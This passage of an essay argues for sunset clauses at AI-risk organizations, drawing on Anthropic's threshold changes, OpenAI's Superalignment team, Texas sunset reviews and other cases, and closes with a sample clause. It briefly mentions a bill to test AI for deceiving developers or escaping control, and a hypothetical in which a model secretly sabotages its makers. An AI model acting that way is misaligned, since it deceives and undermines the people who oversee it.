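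Both changes made the threshold harder to meet. The April change mattered a great deal because the two readings are far apart. By Cotra's reasoning, researchers have to become several times as productive before progress doubles. Even if Anthropic's staff overstated their twelvefold speed-up by a factor of five, AI had more than doubled their productivity by October, and may well have done so months earlier.

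In Anthropic's defence, its explanations for the changes make sense. A threshold meant to catch runaway progress should measure progress, and nobody had written such a definition before. The company lists every change in a public log, which lets anyone trace the pattern. It could also have found a reason for another change, but four months after the last one it declared the threshold met and told its future shareholders so. It is therefore very unlikely that the company was determined never to reach the threshold.

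Readers have to judge, mostly from the company's own description, whether each change clarified the threshold or let the company avoid it. Anthropic could make that easier by reporting against both the old and new wording for a year after any change. In November, it could then have told investors whether it had also met the February version of the threshold and, if so, in which month.

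## Closing dates: sunset clauses for organizations and programmes

Anthropic could cross every threshold in its policy and stay in business, whereas a sunset clause can close an organization altogether.

The simplest clause sets a closing date. The organization then closes whether or not its founders were right, and lock-in can't prevent this because nobody has to change their mind. A clause can instead depend on an event, such as the end of an epidemic. That suits a risk whose timing is unknown, but the staff can argue that the event hasn't quite happened, and it may never happen. The clause most relevant to thesis lock-in sets a date but lets an outside body renew the organization, so somebody has to argue the founding claim again to people who can refuse renewal.

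### AI organizations that closed without a clause

No organization founded on a view of AI risk, high or low, seems to have adopted a sunset clause. The nearest example is in an American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems for dangers such as deceiving their developers or escaping control. The testing programme would end after seven years "unless renewed by Congress".

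Congress would have years of test results to consider by then, because the department would have to report every year. But the officials running the programme would write the reports, and under the bill they would recommend standards, licences and monitoring, not assess whether the programme is still necessary. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of its technical governance team, calls the bill "an exciting step". The bill has not become law.

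AI-risk groups do close or nearly close, but for other reasons. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which pressed Congress for safety laws. He wrote that the group would have to shut down unless it found new funding within 30 days.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 because its managers decided to step back. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, and in its last few years had mostly supported work on AI risk. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, that many of the grants they liked best were legally awkward, and that other funders had entered the field. A lower estimate of the danger from AI was not among the reasons.

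The managers were to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new funding round in which some of them would take part. The rest, about $1 million, would start a successor, which EA Funds named the Transformative AI Fund. The managers didn't pass on the old name because they thought the new team should earn its own reputation. This was scrupulous towards donors, but the money and several of the people stayed in work based on the same premise.

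### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

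According to a footnote to the announcement, success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. This criterion is close to PauseAI's condition for ending a pause and is about as hard to check.

A deadline for a result differs from a sunset clause, under which the team would have closed when the deadline came unless someone had made a fresh decision to keep it. OpenAI said when it hoped to have an answer, but not what would happen to the team if it had none. In a footnote, the company said only that, if confidence fell short, it hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately". If the problem had been only half solved by mid-2027, the team could have asked for four more years. Its failure would even have been a good argument for granting them, because it would have suggested that the problem was hard.

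OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months, within days of Sutskever and Leike leaving. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. The team's mid-2027 deadline therefore did not secure its existence or its resources until then. OpenAI had also published no conditions for closing the team early, so outsiders can't infer from the closure that the company had become less worried about superintelligence. A good clause would have guaranteed the team its resources until mid-2027 and required a decision then on whether to continue.

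### The Y2K centre

An organization can set a closing date most easily when the danger it addresses has an end date. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. In December 1998, officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations and saw the need for a body to coordinate repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington two months later with World Bank funding. It had a budget of $1 million, according to *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, and mostly passed information between national coordinators in about 170 countries.

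The new year brought only minor faults. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) published its final report in February. It had also planned to monitor the leap day, 29 February, and was due to disband the next day.

The Center could close without anyone settling how serious the danger had been. Critics pointed out that countries that had spent little fared about as well as those that had spent a lot, and asked whether much of the money had been wasted. The Center replied that late starters had benefited from other people's work and from better tools. Repairing a line of business code cost a dollar or two in 1996 and a few cents by the end. The Center still believed the threat had been serious, but accepted that nobody would ever know its full extent, because people had fixed the most critical systems in time.

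From September 1999 the Center also published three reports predicting few, if any, serious disruptions, although alarming reports would have been more useful to an organization hoping to grow. Its staff may have found this easier because their work would be over within months. But the Center was trying to prevent panic, which gave it a reason to reassure people whether or not it was about to close.

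### Texas's scheduled reviews

Texas has outsiders decide whether to renew its state agencies. Under a 1977 law, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 134 agencies and other bodies due for review by 2037, although the state can't abolish a few of them, such as river authorities.

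The agency first writes an evaluation of itself. The commission's staff then investigate, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. Their first question is whether Texas still needs the agency. The agency replies at a public hearing. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, votes on what to recommend, and the legislature decides. An abolished agency has up to a year to finish its business.

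The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives these totals since 1977:

| Outcome or activity | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews of agencies and programmes | 603 |
| Agencies and programmes abolished outright | 42 |
| Agencies and programmes abolished, with their work moved or merged | 54 |
| Agencies and programmes renewed | No total given |

For every hundred reviews, about seven agencies have been abolished outright and nine transferred or merged. Subtracting the abolitions from the reviews would not give the number of agencies renewed, because the commission counts an agency again each time it is reviewed. The legislature could have abolished any of these agencies without a sunset law, so the abolitions can't all be credited to the law.

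In 2025 the reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been too passive and had no clear vision of its future. The legislature declined to pass a bill renewing the commission, so it closed, and the state's licensing department now runs the lottery.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups have used the sunset process to expand government. It blames a "must pass" rule for renewal bills and wants the commission to concentrate on abolishing things. An AI-risk organization's renewal could similarly add projects without anyone examining its thesis.

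### A foundation that spent everything

Some foundations choose to spend all their money and close. Chuck Feeney set up the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and wanted to give his fortune away while he was alive. The foundation gave away more than $8 billion, allocated its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, according to its own history, *Our Story*. Its staff peaked at 124 in 2010, and it shut its regional offices as the work ran down (*Atlantic by the Numbers*).

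Closing took a lot of planning. Lurie (2020), in *Operating for Limited Life*, describes how Atlantic adapted its staffing and computer systems to its final years and tried to preserve what it had learned. In the four years after the last allocations, Atlantic paid out some of the money, monitored its grants and published lessons.

Atlantic's closure shows that a large organization can close on schedule, but Atlantic had an easier task than an AI-risk group would. Closing fulfilled its founder's idea, while closing an AI-risk group might mean admitting that its founders were wrong. Atlantic's last and largest series of grants also went to a fellowship programme that would carry its aims forward.

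### Who decides, and on what evidence

A charity's staff, board and donors are poorly suited to vote on its renewal, and the donors mostly gave because they believed its premise. But a panel of only critics might close the charity whatever the evidence. The charity could let supporters and critics each name some panel members, who would then choose the rest.

The question the panel is asked matters as much as its membership. If members have to decide only whether some risk remains, they will nearly always renew. For example, if closing a charity that turns out to be needed does 50 times as much harm as keeping one that isn't, the panel should renew whenever it sees more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) that the charity will be needed. Evidence about AI is unlikely to bring a reasonable person's estimate that low. It would be better to ask the panel whether someone with no ties to the charity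 should found it today, given what else the money could do.

A sunset clause also has to cover money and staff. America's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, closed at the start of October 2021. Within days, its chair, Eric Schmidt, launched a private project to continue making recommendations on AI and national competitiveness (SCSP, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project*, 2021). The commission's executive director became the project's chief executive. The commission was concerned more with national power than with catastrophe, and its leaders were free to continue their work. But if an AI-risk group's leaders can reopen under another name the same week, with the same money, a closing date won't make them re-examine its thesis. Leftover money should go outside the field. Staff should get a few months' severance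 pay, because people who face immediate unemployment will fight for renewal whatever they think of the evidence.

The date is the hardest choice because nobody knows when, or whether, AI will cause a catastrophe. An organization can base the date on its own forecasts. A group that says people will probably lose control of AI by 2032 should not schedule its first review for 2045. If its forecasts shift to later years, as those behind *AI 2027* did in 2025, the review should keep its original date, and the panel can consider whether the shift was reasonable.

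### A sample clause

Imagine a charity that opens in January 2027. Its founders think there is a 20% chance that AI acting against its makers' wishes will kill at least a million people by 2050. They could adopt this clause:

1. The charity closes on 31 December 2032 unless a panel votes by the end of 2031 to renew it. A renewal lasts five years, after which the same rules apply again.
2. The panel has seven members. The board names two, two prominent critics of the charity name one each, and those four choose the other three. Nobody may serve who has worked for the charity, given it money or received money from it.
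3. The panel reads the charity's registered forecasts and their results, the charity's case for renewal, and a case against it by an outside critic with the same budget.
4. Renewal takes five votes. The panel may renew only if its median estimate of the catastrophe is at least 10% and it would advise a new donor to found the charity today.
5. On closure, staff receive six months' pay. A tenth of the remaining money goes into a trust for five years, and the rest buys malaria nets.
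6. While the trust lasts, the panel may use it to reopen the charity if new evidence brings its estimate back above 10%.

Suppose first that the founders overstated the risk. By 2031 AI runs much of the economy and has had many opportunities to do harm, but has caused nothing worse than ordinary accidents. The panel thinks this record was 30% likely if the catastrophe is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. Starting from the founders' estimate of 20%, Bayes' rule gives 8.6%, which is below the clause's 10% threshold, so the charity closes. Its staff may object that the AI is biding its time, and they may lower their estimate much less. The clause works here because the founders chose the threshold in 2027, before they knew the panel's estimate would fall below it.

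Now suppose that the risk is real but the catastrophe won't come until 2041. In 2028 governments agree to slow AI down, and by 2031 nobody has trusted it with anything vital. There has again been no disaster, but the panel puts the chance of such a quiet period at 76% if the catastrophe is coming and 80% if it isn't, so its estimate of the risk falls only to about 19%. If its members would also advise a new donor to found the charity, they can renew it until the end of 2037, and a later panel can renew it again. The panel must therefore consider what AI was in a position to do, as well as how many years have passed without a disaster.

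The clause fails if AI becomes powerful early, behaves well for a decade and still causes the catastrophe in 2041. In 2031 the panel can't tell this future from one in which the risk was overstated, so it closes the charity more than eight years before the disaster. If it estimates the chance of catastrophe at 8.6%, it should expect to make this mistake in about one closure out of twelve. The trust can help correct the mistake only if there are warning signs. For example, if testers in 2035 catch a leading model secretly sabotaging its makers, and the panel considers this six times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, its estimate rises to 36% and the charity can reopen.

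A group founded on the belief that the risk is low could reverse the threshold in this clause and close unless the panel still puts the chance below, say, 2%.

### Closing at the wrong moment

The main objection to sunset clauses is that they can end an organization just when people need it. PREDICT, a programme of the US Agency for International Development, began in 2009 and looked for viruses that might cause a pandemic. It ended in September 2019, when its second five-year contract expired, though its partners got an extension without new money (CNN, 2020). COVID-19 appeared within months. The expiry worked much like a sunset clause, except that nobody had to establish whether the danger had passed.

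The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear security, stopped its nuclear grants at the end of 2023. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* describes the grants as part of a type of programme that was "time-limited by design". A review had concluded that this programme would not reach its goals in time. The foundation committed $30 million to a final round of work, but Toma (2022) estimated that its departure would still leave a gap of about $5 million a year. The foundation's published evaluation found that it had left "at a sensitive moment", when global risks were heightened. The foundation said it was leaving because the programme wouldn't succeed, and it still took the danger of nuclear war seriously.

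Renewal, the usual reply to this objection, works only if the decision comes before the staff have found other jobs, so the sample clause puts the vote a year ahead of the closing date. UC Davis' *PREDICT Receives Extension for COVID-19 Pandemic Emergency Response* announced a six-month emergency extension that took effect on 1 April 2020, when the pandemic was already well under way.

The objection also can't settle the question by itself, because any organization founded on a future danger can say it will soon be needed, and a locked-in one will keep saying so indefinitely. The objection carries more weight when nobody else does the same work. People who would have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 could turn to several other funders, but a panel should want much stronger evidence before closing the only group able to test AI models for a particular danger.
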